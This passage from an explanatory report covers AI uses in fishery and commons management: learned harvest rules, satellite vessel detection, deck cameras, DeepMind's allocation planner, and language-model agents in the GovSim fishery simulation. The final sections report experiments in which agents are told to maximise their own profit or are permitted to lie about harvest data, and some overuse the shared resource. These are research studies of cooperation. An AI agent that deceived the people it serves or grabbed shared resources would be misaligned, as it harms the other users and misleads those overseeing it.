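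In *MOOR*, Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues describe a program that estimates how a fishery works from past records of catches and fishing effort, then uses that estimate to plan, which avoids dangerous experiments on live fish. They tested the resulting policies in the simulated fishery that had produced the records, where the true settings were known. In one case, the program's estimates of three of the four settings were off by about 10%, but its policy scored only about 3% less than one based on the true settings.

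This was an easy test, however. The records contained 50 years of error-free data, and the program was given the form of the equations. One equation assumes that the catch equals fishing effort times the size of the stock times a fixed constant. Off Newfoundland, trawlers needed less effort to catch a given share of the cod as the stock declined, so the constant rose. A program that learned from the Newfoundland records while assuming a fixed constant could repeat the department's mistake.

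Many lakes and rivers have no such records. *Using AI to GO FISH*, published in July 2026 by NCEAS, an ecological research center in California, describes a project to set common data standards for inland fisheries. The project's leaders say that data are often entirely missing for the most important fisheries. They are trying to determine which field measurements managers most need to collect, since satellites cannot replace them.

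A learned rule is also hard to question. A country that dislikes a tuna limit can see how much of the change came from the catch rate and challenge that figure. The walleye network has thousands of numbers, none of which means anything on its own. Researchers can plot what it recommends, since it uses only two measurements, but the plots can be puzzling. At high stock levels, the trophy rule allows a smaller share of the fish to be caught as the stock grows. An official would have trouble defending that to anglers, and might not know whether it was a clever strategy or the result of a flaw in the training.

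Managers may not need to use the network itself. For total catch or steady catch, a simple rule with well-chosen settings did just as well in the walleye study. For trophy fishing, they could write down the main strategy the network learned, which is to close the lake after a large hatch and reopen it when those fish are big. They could test this rule in the same simulation to see how much of the 30% gain it keeps. Anglers could then understand the rule well enough to argue about it, and could tell the managers if the large hatch never happened in their lake.

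## Machine monitoring of fishing at sea

A harvest rule protects a stock only if boats stay within the catch it allows, and the open sea is much harder to watch than a canal in Valencia. Programs can now find fishing boats in satellite images covering most of the waters where industrial fleets work, and they can help people review video from cameras on deck. Officials still have to act on what the programs find, and fishing companies can also use AI to find more fish.

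### Finding boats that do not broadcast

Many ships carry a transponder for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and position every few seconds to prevent collisions. Researchers can use a ship's movements to estimate when it is fishing. But not every boat has to use AIS, and captains can switch it off or falsify their positions. Many governments require fishing boats to carry a separate tracker, called a vessel monitoring system, that reports privately to the authorities.

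Satellite radar can find a boat whether or not it broadcasts. The satellite sends pulses to the sea and measures what bounces back, which works at night and through clouds. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used radar images from 2017 to 2021 to map vessels in the coastal waters that hold over three-quarters of the world's industrial activity at sea. Paolo and several of the others work at Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks fishing by satellite. Their method has four steps:

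1. A formula picks out pixels that are much brighter than the water around them.
2. A neural network rejects false alarms and estimates the length of each remaining object.
3. A matching program looks for an AIS broadcast that could have come from the same vessel.
4. Another network judges whether the vessel is a fishing boat.

Matching is difficult because a vessel rarely broadcasts at the exact moment the satellite passes. Suppose a 25-meter trawler moving at 10 knots broadcasts its position four minutes before the radar image. It should be about 1.2 km farther along by then, but it may have turned or slowed. The program uses a year of past AIS tracks to calculate how likely a vessel of that type and speed is to be at each spot. If two bright dots are equally likely and one seems to be 60 meters long, the program matches the trawler to the other. A dot with no match is a vessel the public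 cannot track. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier version of this method to show that boats without AIS did about 35% of the longline fishing north of Madagascar.

The network identifies fishing boats from their estimated length and their surroundings, such as the depth, the distance from port and the usual traffic. It does not examine the boat's image, which is only a few pixels long. In tests it was right about 90% of the time. That is accurate enough for a map, but a court would want stronger evidence against a particular captain than the boat's estimated length and location.

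Paolo and colleagues found that 72% to 76% of industrial fishing was missing from public tracking by the Automatic Identification System (AIS), compared with 21% to 30% of other vessel activity. In AIS data alone, Europe and Asia appear to have about the same amount of fishing, but in satellite radar images, 70% of the world's detected fishing vessels are in Asia.

These figures do not measure lawbreaking, though allAfrica's *Illegal Fishing Is Thriving in African Waters* (2026) cites them just after saying that most illegal fishing is not caught. An untracked boat may be exempt from AIS, in an area with poor reception, or reporting to its government on a private tracker.

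False alarms make up at most about 2% of detections. Missed boats are a bigger problem. The method finds more than 95% of vessels over 50 meters long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 meters, but far fewer of the smaller ones. Vargas Poulsen (2026), in *Ask Global Fishing Watch*, describes an effort to find some of the world's more than two million small fishing boats in sharper optical images. Even in these images, a boat 5 to 10 meters long covers only a handful of pixels, and the program can confuse it with a whitecap or sunlight glinting on the water. Optical images also require daylight and a clear sky.

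### Fishing in protected areas

Two studies that *Science* published on the same day in July 2025 reported seemingly contradictory results. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) found industrial fishing in 47% of the world's coastal marine protected areas between 2022 and 2024. Public tracking missed two-thirds of the vessels the study detected. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) found an average of only one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometers in these areas on each satellite pass, about a ninth of the density in unprotected coastal waters.

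Both studies used radar and AIS data, but Seguin and colleagues looked at about 6,000 areas, many of which allow industrial fishing, while Raynor and colleagues looked at 1,380 that ban it. In her GIJN account, *Using AI and Satellites to Track Illegal Fishing in Marine Protected Areas*, Jennifer Raynor says the broader study found about eight times as many vessels as hers did in areas with a ban. Raynor is a trustee of Global Fishing Watch, which supplied data for both studies.

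Seguin and colleagues also report that 80% of the vessels in the most strictly protected category were untracked. This is compatible with Raynor's result, since the total number of vessels there could be small. UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* reports that AIS missed almost 90% of the fishing vessels that radar detected in Raynor's study. A government that relied on AIS alone would miss most fishing vessels, even where there were few of them.

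One supporting argument is weaker. Among the 455 areas with the most frequent radar images, 25% had no fishing vessels in any image. Among all areas with at least one image, the share was 42%, which UC Santa Barbara says strengthened the case that fishing was rare. But some of that increase may come from having fewer images per area. If a boat fishes in an area one day in ten, a single image will miss it 90% of the time, while 60 images taken on different days will almost certainly show it at least once.

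Neither study shows that the bans caused the low levels of fishing. Governments may have strictly protected areas where few boats wanted to fish anyway. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness mattered more than its level of protection.

### Cameras on deck

Some fisheries require cameras on deck because satellites can track a boat but can't show what its crew throws back. Reviewers use the video to identify the catch, count discarded fish and look for seabirds or turtles caught in the gear. Watching all of it takes so much labor that agencies and companies are training software to find the parts worth watching. Dirty lenses, piles of overlapping fish and species that look alike cause mistakes.

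Even a fairly accurate program can be wrong about most of the hauls it flags. Suppose a fleet hauls in its nets 1,000 times and illegally discards fish during 10 of those hauls. A program that flags 90% of the hauls with illegal discards and 5% of the others will flag 9 illegal hauls and about 50 legal ones. Reviewers would have to watch only about 59 hauls instead of 1,000. But if the agency issued a fine for every flagged haul, about five out of six fines would be mistakes.

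Human review can also be cheap if it is used to check fishers' reports. In British Columbia's hook-and-line groundfish fishery, reviewers compare a random 10% of the fishing events on each trip with the skipper's logbook. Skippers don't know which events the reviewers will choose, so they have a reason to record all of them accurately. The fisher still gives the first account of the catch and can explain a discrepancy.

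Fishers often object to cameras because the deck is their workplace and, on long trips, part of their home. Video can also reveal fishing spots that they would rather keep from competitors, and an agency that collects it to check discards may later use it for something else. Before the cameras go on, the fishers and the agency need to agree on who owns the footage, who may see it and when it must be deleted. In 2023 a US appeals court struck down a rule requiring charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry GPS trackers, partly because the government had not addressed the owners' privacy concerns.

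### From a detection to a penalty

A case in Panama shows how much work follows a detection. On January 10, 2025, officials found boats apparently fishing in the Cordillera de Coiba, a protected area of about 67,000 square kilometers where longlining is illegal. The fisheries authority alerted the environment ministry and the National Aeronaval Service, and the three agencies tracked the boats and warned them to leave. Mongabay's *What happened to the vessels Panama busted in 2025* (2026) reports that the captains ignored the warnings and that the authorities seized seven of the 21 boats on January 20.

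The officials then had to prove what the boats had been doing. Global Fishing Watch's *From Detection to Deterrence*, which mentions only 14 boats, describes how the organization's analysts helped. They used data from Panama's own vessel monitoring system, so these boats had not been hiding their positions from the government. Longliners often travel slowly for long periods, which an inexperienced observer can mistake for fishing. The analysts therefore studied each boat's whole voyage, and officials checked the tracks against logbooks and landing records where they had them. Panamanian law also bans traveling below six knots or on an irregular course inside the area, which a track can prove much more directly than it can prove fishing.

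During 2025 the fisheries authority fined several vessels, penalized captains and temporarily suspended licenses. About a year after the detection, several cases were still under appeal. Mongabay's *Panama conducts large illegal fishing bust in protected Pacific waters* (2025) says that the boats were registered in Panama, so the government had authority over both the waters and the fleet, an advantage that many countries lack. Global Fishing Watch reports that illegal activity in the area has since fallen, but it gives no figures and has an interest in the project's success.

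In July 2026 Global Fishing Watch gave Gabon's authorities a report on where to look for suspicious vessels, according to FiskerForum's *Satellite intelligence leads to illegal trawler arrests* (2026). Gabonese inspectors and marines were patrolling on a ship belonging to the conservation group Sea Shepherd when the ship's radar detected five trawlers in a marine reserve. Sea Shepherd's *Three Industrial Trawlers Arrested Fishing in Marine Protected Area in Gabon* (2026) says that one trawler cut its net loose and fled toward international waters. The patrol caught it and recovered the net as evidence. Satellites could not have shown whether the trawlers were licensed, but the inspectors boarded three of them and found that none had a valid license.

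Ivembi (2026) reports in *Pêche illégale au large de Mayumba* that the other two trawlers escaped. The fisheries ministry took over the case three days later to question the captains and crews and write the formal reports. By late August the owner of the three captured boats had reached a settlement. In ten years, the partnership between Gabon and Sea Shepherd has led to the seizure of 16 vessels.

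Countries would still need patrols even if they could detect more boats. In the allAfrica article, the aerospace engineer Wanjiku Chebet Kanjumba proposes 24 satellites that would pass over the Somali Basin, a rich tuna ground off East Africa, about every 1.1 hours. The system would cost $347 million over five years, or about $25 per confirmed detection. That works out to nearly 14 million detections, or 7,600 a day. If only one in a thousand required inspection, patrols would still have to reach seven or eight boats every day. Kanjumba says enforcement is the harder problem, because neighboring countries would have to share the patrols and be willing to act.

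The design also raises a problem with evidence. The satellites would collect about 690 gigabytes a day, but ground stations could receive 360 at most, so a program in orbit would have to discard the rest. Nobody could later recover a discarded image that might have cleared a captain. The fisheries specialist Francisco Blaha points out in *The vicissitudes of "electronic evidence" in fisheries cases* that rules of evidence differ between countries and that even software experts can find the programs behind digital evidence hard to understand.

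Monitoring may still deter some captains from fishing illegally, since those who expect a patrol have good reason to stay away. Raynor says that evidence of illegal fishing fell substantially at Costa Rica's Cocos Island National Park after the authorities introduced satellite and radar tracking, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

### Monitors who answer to the fishers

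Machine monitoring can cover areas that no group of fishers could patrol. But in the successful communities Ostrom studied, the monitors were mostly resource users or people who answered to them, and they knew things that satellites can't detect. The detective in Hirano, for example, could learn that the villagers were cutting poles to save their vegetables. From above, a boat with a failing engine may look much like one that is fishing, so somebody needs to hear from the captain before deciding on a fine.

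Tracking can also burden cooperative boats the most, because those that report their positions are the easiest to investigate. Panama's fishing industry has complained of unequal treatment by the fisheries authority. La Prensa quotes an adviser to the industry's national council as saying that more than 20 Panamanian boats received fines totaling over $300,000 in two months. If fishers think the authorities punish only the boats they can easily see, they have less reason to keep reporting their positions. Radar could make enforcement fairer by detecting boats that don't report theirs.

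Publishing monitoring data would help fishers see whether their competitors are obeying the rules. Global Fishing Watch publishes its map for free. But fishers did not appoint the organization and cannot dismiss it, so they need a way to challenge its findings through an authority that answers to them.

Monitoring boats is still a minor use of AI among people who work in ocean conservation. OCTO's *The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Ocean Conservation and Management* (2026) surveyed members of its mailing lists, and 190 responded. Just over half used AI. Of the 100 who described how, 37% mentioned writing and editing, while 5% mentioned monitoring human activity at sea. Of the 92 who described uses they would like to try, 13% mentioned such monitoring. People interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, and few respondents may work in fisheries enforcement, so these figures are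 weak evidence of what coast guards do. In September 2026, Global Fishing Watch (2026) announced a partnership with the research institute Ai2 to bring AI agents to ocean monitoring, with human oversight.

### Using AI to find fish

Fishing crews can also use AI to predict where fish will be. Phoenix TV's *AI海上找鱼提升产量15%* (2026) claims in its headline that this raises output by 15%, but does not explain how the gain was measured. A better test would be to give the software to randomly chosen boats and compare their catches with the rest of the fleet's.

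If the gain is real, its effect on the stock depends on how the fishery limits its catch. Suppose the five users of the lake limit how many days they fish, and normally catch half the stock in that time. If software helps them catch 15% more, they will take 57.5 tons from a full lake. The remaining 42.5 tons will double to 85, and the stock will keep shrinking by 15% a month. A limit on the total catch would prevent this, as long as the users obeyed it.

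Better fish-finding can also mislead the people who set that limit. Suppose the average catch rate for southern bluefin tuna is 1.42, the top of the range in which the formula makes no change. If better software then lets crews catch 15% more for the same effort, and the other inputs are neutral, the formula will raise a limit of 20,647 tonnes by about 2,787 tonnes, although there are no more tuna than before. Statisticians could correct for this if they knew which boats used the software and how much it helped, but they would probably have to get that information from the fishing companies.

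## An AI planner that allocates a shared pool to people

The programs described so far estimate stocks, recommend catch limits or find boats, but people still decide how to divide the catch. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, tests an AI planner that sets how much each person receives from a shared pool. Groups of four people played an online game for money, and they earned more under the planner than under standard rules such as equal shares. However, they did about as well under a one-line formula, which they preferred to the planner.

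### A field of flowers

The four players share a pool of up to 200 units, which the game presents as flowers in a field. Each round, a manager gives each player some of the flowers. The player keeps some as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. If the manager hands out the whole pool, the next pool is 1.4 times what the players return, up to 200, and an empty pool never recovers.

The players can therefore keep two-sevenths of what they receive, about 29%, without shrinking the pool. From a full pool, that is 57 flowers a round, or about 14 each. But if the manager always divides the pool equally, each player has a reason to keep more. A returned flower becomes 1.4 flowers, which the manager splits four ways, so the player who returned it gets back only 0.35 of a flower next round.

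The manager could instead give more to players who return more. Koster and colleagues used a formula that mixes the two approaches:

player's share = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player's last return ÷ everyone's last returns)

R is the size of the pool, and w is the weight on equal shares. If w is 1, everyone gets the same, and if w is 0, shares are proportional to returns. The first round is always equal. Suppose the players last returned 20, 10, 10 and 0 flowers, and the pool is full:

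| Rule | Returned 20 | Returned 10 | Returned 10 | Returned 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Half and half (w = 0.5) | 75 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The pool could be full after such small returns only if the manager had held most of it back. In the experiments, the manager handed out the whole pool under these rules, so returns totaling 40 would have grown to 56, and each share would have been 28% of the figure in the table.

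With a pool of 56, the proportional rule gives the player who returned 20 a share of 28, which is their own return plus 40%. Below the 200 limit, the rule in effect turns the commons into four private accounts. This removes the temptation to live off other people's returns, but a player who returns nothing even once gets nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return and are permanently excluded. A player who keeps half of every share drops out more slowly, because their account shrinks by 30% a round.

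### Practicing on imitation players

Training the planner by trial and error takes far more games than people could play, so the researchers first built simulated players. They recorded 537 games in which groups played under random shares, mixtures of equal and proportional shares, or an early version of the planner. They trained neural networks on these games to predict how much a player would return, based on everyone's share, everyone's last return, the size of the pool and a memory of earlier rounds. This method, called imitation learning, assumes only that new players will behave much like the recorded ones, not that people are selfish or good at arithmetic.

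The researchers kept four of these imitation players, choosing ones that earned a lot under the standard rules and little under random shares. They then trained the planner, another neural network, on games with these players. Each round, the planner received the players' last shares and returns and the size of the pool, and it set how much to give each player and how much to hold back. The training algorithm adjusted the planner 500,000 times to increase the total that the four players kept over 40 rounds. This goal did not reward equality or a pool that was still full when the game ended.

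A planner trained this way could learn to exploit quirks of the imitation players that real people don't share, much as a harvest rule can exploit flaws in a simulated fishery. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this research by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), describes a further difficulty. Researchers need a good model of people to train a planner, but they cannot record how people behave under the planner until it exists. They can only really check the planner by trying it on new people.

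### Who was still playing after 40 rounds

The first experiment had 640 participants from Britain and the United States in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each of four managers. The players didn't know how many rounds there would be. To discourage them from grabbing flowers near the end, the researchers paid them what they had earned up to a randomly chosen round.

| Manager | Games in which the pool lasted | Games in which all four players lasted | Inequality of earnings (Gini coefficient) |
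|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Half and half | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI planner | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

A Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. The study is not entirely clear about whether the 55% refers to all 40 games or only to the 26 in which the pool lasted, but only the first reading gives a whole number of games (22).

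Koster and colleagues report that groups under the AI earned about 150% more than those under proportional shares, the best of the other rules. Inequality was lowest under the equal and half-and-half rules mainly because hardly anyone earned much.

The planner was better than the proportional rule at keeping people in the game, but it did not sustain the pool significantly longer. The proportional rule often preserved the pool by driving out most of the players. The last player left had no rivals and so no reason to rush to take from the pool, like the one program in the simulated orchard that could drive others away.

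The pool still ran out in about a third of the games the AI managed. When the researchers let imitation players continue past 40 rounds, games lasted an average of 271 rounds under the AI, 105 under proportional shares and 32 under equal shares. So the planner seems to delay collapse considerably, but it doesn't sustain the pool indefinitely.

### Short exclusions and a forgiving manager

To find out what the planner had learned, the researchers examined its offers and fed it false figures for the size of the pool. The planner gave most of the flowers to the players who returned the most when the pool was low, and shared them more equally as the pool grew. A player who returned nothing usually got nothing for one to five rounds and then a generous offer, which gave that player something to return.

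This resembles the mild penalties in Ostrom's long-lasting commons, except that the planner had only numbers to go on and no way to find out why a player had returned nothing. Exclusion also does less harm in a game than in real life. A fishing family that loses its quota for a season may have to sell its boat, and without a boat it can't use a generous quota the next year.

A version of the planner with no memory of earlier rounds did nearly as well, which suggested that a simple rule based on the current pool and the latest returns might provide most of the benefit.

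### A formula in place of the network

The researchers kept their formula for mixing equal and proportional shares but let the weight on equal shares depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

They tried many exponents on the imitation players, and 22 produced the highest earnings. With an exponent that high, shares stay almost proportional until the pool is nearly full. The following table gives the shares after one player has supplied half of the last returns, two have supplied a quarter each and one has returned nothing:

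| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Supplied half | Supplied a quarter | Returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 80 | 47.5 | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 86 | 45 | 4 |
| 160 | 1% | 80 | 40 | 0.3 |

Players can return only whole flowers, so a player who receives a share of 0.3 has nothing to return. The formula therefore readmits excluded players only when the pool is nearly full. If it divided a small pool more equally, the readmitted players would receive too little to take part properly.

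In the second experiment, with 40 new groups for each manager, both the AI and the formula produced higher earnings than proportional shares and kept more players in the game. Total earnings did not differ significantly between the AI and the formula, but the formula divided them more equally. Koster and colleagues then trained new imitation players on 990 games, used those players to train a new planner, and compared it with the formula in 80 groups each. The new planner's groups earned somewhat more than the formula's, but their earnings were less equal.

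A fourth experiment tested whether the planner would stop working once people got used to it. Eighty new groups played three games in a row, half of them under the new planner and half under proportional shares. The researchers told the groups under proportional shares that the field would last if everyone kept 29%. Earnings were higher under the planner in all three games. They rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under proportional shares.

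Players still preferred the formula to the AI. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. Some of this preference may have come from the better explanation they were given of the formula. The researchers told players that it would give flowers to everyone when the field was full and favor those who returned the most when it wasn't, but said only that the AI aimed to help all the players make as much money as possible. A fairer test would also briefly describe how the AI usually allocates flowers, though nobody could guarantee that it would always behave that way.

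### How a clever player could beat the formula

A formula that players can read is also easier to exploit. Suppose the pool holds 180 flowers and the players receive 86, 45, 45 and 4, as in the table. The two players with 45 return 36 each, and the player with 4 returns nothing. If the first player returns 72, the pool fills up and everyone gets 50 next round. If the first player returns only 62, the pool reaches 188, the formula still mostly rewards returns, and the first player gets about 77. The first player therefore keeps 10 more flowers now and gets about 27 more next round.

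The biggest contributor therefore has a reason to keep the pool just short of full, which hurts the player at the bottom. People who had only a verbal description and 40 rounds may not have noticed this, but a fishing company could hire somebody to work it out. A smaller exponent would make the change less abrupt, but the imitation players earned less with other exponents, so the designers would have to decide how much to give up to protect against this trick.

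A neural network may have similar weaknesses that are harder to find. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that a learned planner is not guaranteed to withstand players who set out to beat it. People who know their games will become training data could also play to influence the next planner. If a real fishery trained a planner on its catch records, the largest fleet would have the most influence over those records.

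Simple rules may still work better in unfamiliar conditions. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, trained a planner for 50 simulated players, each of whom shared several small pools with their neighbors. In the training conditions, nearly all the players ended up cooperating. On new networks and over much longer games, cooperation later declined in some cases and inequality rose.

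A simpler rule that Oin and colleagues derived from the planner worked on all four types of network they tried. It mixes equal shares, proportional shares and a share for the person at the center of each pool, with weights that depend on how rich the group is and how many neighbors that person has. All eight attempts to train the planner without help from simple rules failed, but seven of eight succeeded when it began by imitating a set of rules that included one modeled on Koster and colleagues' formula. The study used no human participants, only simulated players that tended to copy neighbors who were doing better, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond.

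### What the players could not do

Koster and colleagues wanted to know whether allocation alone could sustain a pool, so they chose a setting in which the players could not talk, vote or punish one another. Their experiments therefore compare managers with each other but not with self-government. An obvious further test would be to run the same game with equal shares and text chat, since talking raised earnings in similar laboratory games. If the groups that talked did as well as the AI's groups, they would have little need for the planner.

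The players also could not remove the planner. If they thought the division unfair, they could object only by returning less. The planner could not distinguish this from free riding, so it could get them excluded. The planner alone set the total, divided it and imposed the penalties, though the researchers could have switched it off.

Other parts of the job were much easier than in a real commons. The planner always had exact counts of the flowers and of what each player had returned. Nobody could take more than their share or hide what they took. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their game differs from the usual problem, in which people draw freely from the pool, and suggest thinking of the planner as a manager who sets quotas. But fishery managers who set quotas still have to enforce them. The game is closer to an irrigation system in which farmers owe work on a shared dam and everyone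 can see who turned up.

In *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025), players chose for themselves how much to extract, starting from a preset amount they were free to change. A low preset reduced extraction and a high one increased it, but both effects faded, the low preset's sooner, and extraction ended up about where it was in groups with no preset. The experiment had no AI planner, but it suggests that a manager who can only suggest an amount may have much less influence than one who hands out the shares.

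### A planner trained to win votes

Three years earlier, several of the same researchers had trained a planner for a different goal, which was to win the votes of the people whose money it divided (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*). Every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. Each player chose how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before the planner divided it. The fund restarted from zero every round, so the players had no stock to run down.

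The groups played ten rounds under each of two planners and then voted between them. A planner's share of the votes was the probability that the group would play its final rounds under it. The AI won 66% of votes against a rule that paid equal shares and 61% against one that paid players in proportion to the coins they put in. The closest vote was against a rule that paid players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so someone who gave both of their 2 coins counted as fully generous. The AI won 54.5% of those votes overall, but only 47% when the starting coins were most unequal, which was too close to show which planner players preferred.

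The winning policy was similar to this rival, except that it gave back almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. The researchers also trained 61 people for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but 62% of players preferred the AI. The referees had given too little to poorer players who contributed most of what they had.

This study also has the best evidence for training a planner on imitations of people. The researchers trained a second planner on simulated players who learned to maximize their own earnings. When players started with unequal numbers of coins, 57% of participants preferred the planner trained on imitations, even though the second planner took from the richest player and gave to the other three. Under the second planner, the rich players soon stopped contributing, so the poorer ones lost out too. When everyone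 started with the same number of coins, the two planners were about equally popular.

The later study replaced votes with total earnings as the goal, and that choice seems to have mattered. The second AI planner earned its groups more than the formula did, but players said in the questionnaire that they preferred the formula. The formula would probably have won if the planners had been judged by votes, as in the 2022 study.

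Training a planner to win votes has its own problems. A majority can vote to take from a minority, so Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's goal, as many countries' laws do. Tacchetti and colleagues add that voting without discussion or representatives is only a limited form of democracy. The players could choose between two planners but could not amend either one or propose their own. *HCMD-zero* (2022) goes a little further by removing the researchers' hand-made rival rules. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, it starts with a planner that divides the money at random, has people vote between two copies of it, trains a better planner on the results and repeats. After about seven rounds, people preferred its planner to strong rules designed by humans, though they could still vote only on what the program offered them.

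The 2022 researchers say that their study does not support "AI government" and that elected people should remain responsible for putting policies into effect. They also gave the planner no memory, partly to make it easier to explain and partly so that it could not track what a player had done in earlier rounds. By contrast, *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) describes a planner that infers the hidden traits of simulated users and adjusts their incentives to raise total welfare. If a fisheries agency did this with real people, a fisher might receive a smaller quota because of a guess about their character, and would have trouble proving the guess wrong.

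### Recommendations that people can refuse

A planner may not need the power to impose its decisions. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) had groups of 16 people play a game in which each could pay to benefit all their neighbors in a network. An AI planner recommended which pairs should connect or separate, and the players could accept or refuse. By the last of 15 rounds, 78% were cooperating, compared with 43% in groups whose connections never changed and 61% in groups whose planner tried to cluster cooperators together. The AI tended to place each person who didn't cooperate among a few people who did, rather than isolating them. A simple rule that the researchers derived from its behavior worked about as well.

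The players in this game had no shared stock to exhaust, and refusing a recommendation affected only a few connections. McKee and colleagues suggest that future studies could also let people opt out of the planner altogether. That would be harder to allow in a fishery, because a boat that opted out of its quota could keep fishing the stock it shares with the boats that stayed in. The users would instead have to decide together whether to keep the planner, and they would need a way to meet and vote that the planner does not control.

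## Language-model agents that govern a simulated fishery

The players in Koster and colleagues' game could not talk, vote or change the rules, but in other simulations, language-model agents that share a fishery can do all three. They usually manage the fishery better with institutions than without them, but when there are not enough fish to feed everyone, their votes depend heavily on how the ballot presents a law.

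### Ostrom's principles as software

This work began before language models could hold group discussions. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) wrote six of Ostrom's eight principles as formal rules that a computer can apply, leaving out the right to organize and nested organizations. Under one rule, a member's count of offenses goes up by one when a monitor reports it for taking more than its ration. Another gives the head of the group the power to impose a penalty that matches the count.

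They tested the rules on 100 simulated members and 20 outsiders, who drew on a pool that refilled faster in some periods than in others. A member that broke the rules could not request anything for 5 rounds after a first offense, 10 after a second and 15 after a third, and after that the group expelled it. The researchers switched on the principles one after another and ran each combination 100 times, for up to 500 rounds.

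In the easiest case, all the members obeyed the rules but half the outsiders stole. With clear boundaries alone, every pool ran out after about 140 rounds. Adding rules for dividing the resource helped a fifth of the pools last more than twice as long. When the members could also vote on how to divide it, every pool survived.

In a harder case, half the members cheated and some took too much by accident. The same three principles failed, and four-fifths of the pools ran out before round 140. Monitoring kept nearly all the pools from running out, but the groups expelled members after a single reported offense, so they lost well over half of them, many for honest mistakes. With graduated sanctions, no pool ran out and many more members stayed. A right of appeal let even more members stay, but a few pools ran out because the head sometimes excused deliberate cheats.

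Monitoring also used up resources from the simulated pool. Checking a tenth of the members took about 500 units a round, when the pool could supply about 4,000. When all the members were honest, this much monitoring emptied every pool before round 150. When half of them cheated, it saved 70% of the pools, while checking only 1% of members saved none. A real group would have to choose how much to monitor without knowing how many of its members cheat.

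These tests can't establish Pitt and colleagues' conclusion that the principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting electronic institution. The programmers decided in advance that agents could become more honest after a penalty. Voting also had an unfair advantage, because members chose a method of division every round, while the outside authority used for comparison reconsidered its choice only every 50. An authority that reconsidered as often might have done just as well.

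### Five agents and a lake

Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which language models act as the five users of the lake for up to twelve simulated months. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then learn what everyone took and discuss it without a script. The instructions avoid steering them toward either greed or cooperation. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses for good. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

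The results come from models released in 2024 or earlier and are now mostly of historical interest. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. Discussion helped, as it does in experiments with people. Among the four most successful models, overuse was 22% higher when the agents could not talk.

Agreements were also fragile. In one test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined them. The newcomer was instructed to maximize its own profit and did not know what the others had agreed. The survival rate fell to 33.3%, though in some runs the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

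Piatti and colleagues also tried a version of the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups lasted four months longer on average. But the stated amount was the sustainable catch, which many agents had trouble working out themselves. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. The improvement may therefore come more from help with arithmetic than from moral reasoning.

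Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. The models succeeded or failed as they had in the original study. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3, sustained the fish population in every run and caught almost as much as possible.

Some runs mixed models in the same group. GPT-4o-mini tends to take too much in the first month, before anyone has spoken, and then agrees to take less. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived every run, but with two GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, only one run in three lasted the full year. Four GPT-4-turbo agents, which did perfectly on their own, could not make up for even one GPT-4o-mini agent. A community of careful users may therefore fail because one member takes too much at the start, even if that member is willing to cooperate afterward.

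The most surprising result came from replacing the fishery with a shared house that filled up with trash, where each agent had to decide how much to remove. The underlying mathematics was the same, but five models that had ruined the lake within two months kept the house habitable for the full year in every run. Some of the agents discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the habit from text about household chores. If so, a model's success with one shared resource is weak evidence about how it will handle another.

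### Electing a leader

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to the simulated lake. Four candidates, instructed to be anything from altruistic to competitive, each write a plan for the fishery, and the other agents vote. The winner's plan guides the group, but every agent still chooses its own catch. Only the leader sees the true harvest figures, and in half the runs the instructions allow agents to lie about what they know.

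Across three models, groups with elections lasted more than twice as long as groups without leaders and caught 55% more fish in total. In a test with 20 agents, all running GPT-4.1 with instructions to be honest, leaderless groups ruined the lake in the first cycle of every run, while groups with elections lasted all six cycles in 90% of runs.

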